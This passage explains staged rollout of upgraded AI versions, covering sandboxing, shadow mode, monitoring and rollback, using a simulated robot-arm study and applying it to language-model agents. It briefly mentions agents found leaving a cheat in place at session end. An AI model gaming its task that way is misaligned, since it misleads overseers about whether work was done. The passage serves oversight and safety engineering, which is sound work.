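Where no proof is possible, engineers can release a new version in stages. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The study did not involve language models, but the stages would be much the same for them:

1. Software checks that the new version fits the existing interfaces and permissions and that the old version can still be restored.
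2. The new version runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.
3. It runs in shadow mode, receiving live inputs beside the old version while only the old version controls the arm.
4. If the results meet set thresholds, the new version takes over.
5. Monitoring continues, and the system restores the old version if the new one does badly.

Qin and colleagues supplied a mixture of good upgrades and deliberately faulty ones over six rounds, and repeated the experiment 15 times.

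| In the final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The initial checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and no good ones. Of the problems found before activation, 40% got past the sandbox and were found in shadow running. These included every case in which the new version kept retrying an action erratically, which happened only under live timing.

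Staged upgrades caused no unsafe activation in any round, but this does not prove that they never will. Even if all 90 rounds counted as independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to upgrades and conditions like those tested. Qin and colleagues also chose the faults themselves, and a real upgrade may fail in a way they did not anticipate.

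For a language-model agent, shadow running would mean also sending the live context to the new model and recording the next step it proposes without carrying it out. This would test a hot swap at every step, because the new model would read the same record it would inherit. But it would test only one step at a time, since the old model's action determines what happens next. The failures that Wu and colleagues found, where a cheat remained at the end of a session, might not show up in any single proposal. To find those, engineers could copy unfinished sessions into a sandbox and let the new model complete them.

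In Qin and colleagues' experiment, rollback restored a safe, working state in only about 80% of cases. A Simplex fallback controller would do better because it takes over while recovery is still provably possible, whereas this system reacted only after the new version's behaviour had drifted. For a language-model agent, rollback would also be a second hot swap. The old model would continue from a record partly written by the new one, and might pick up the new model's habits. Rollback could not undo messages already sent. The harness could reduce the damage by holding back irreversible tool calls, such as payments, until the new model has passed its monitoring period. A shield could enforce this rule because it is about events.
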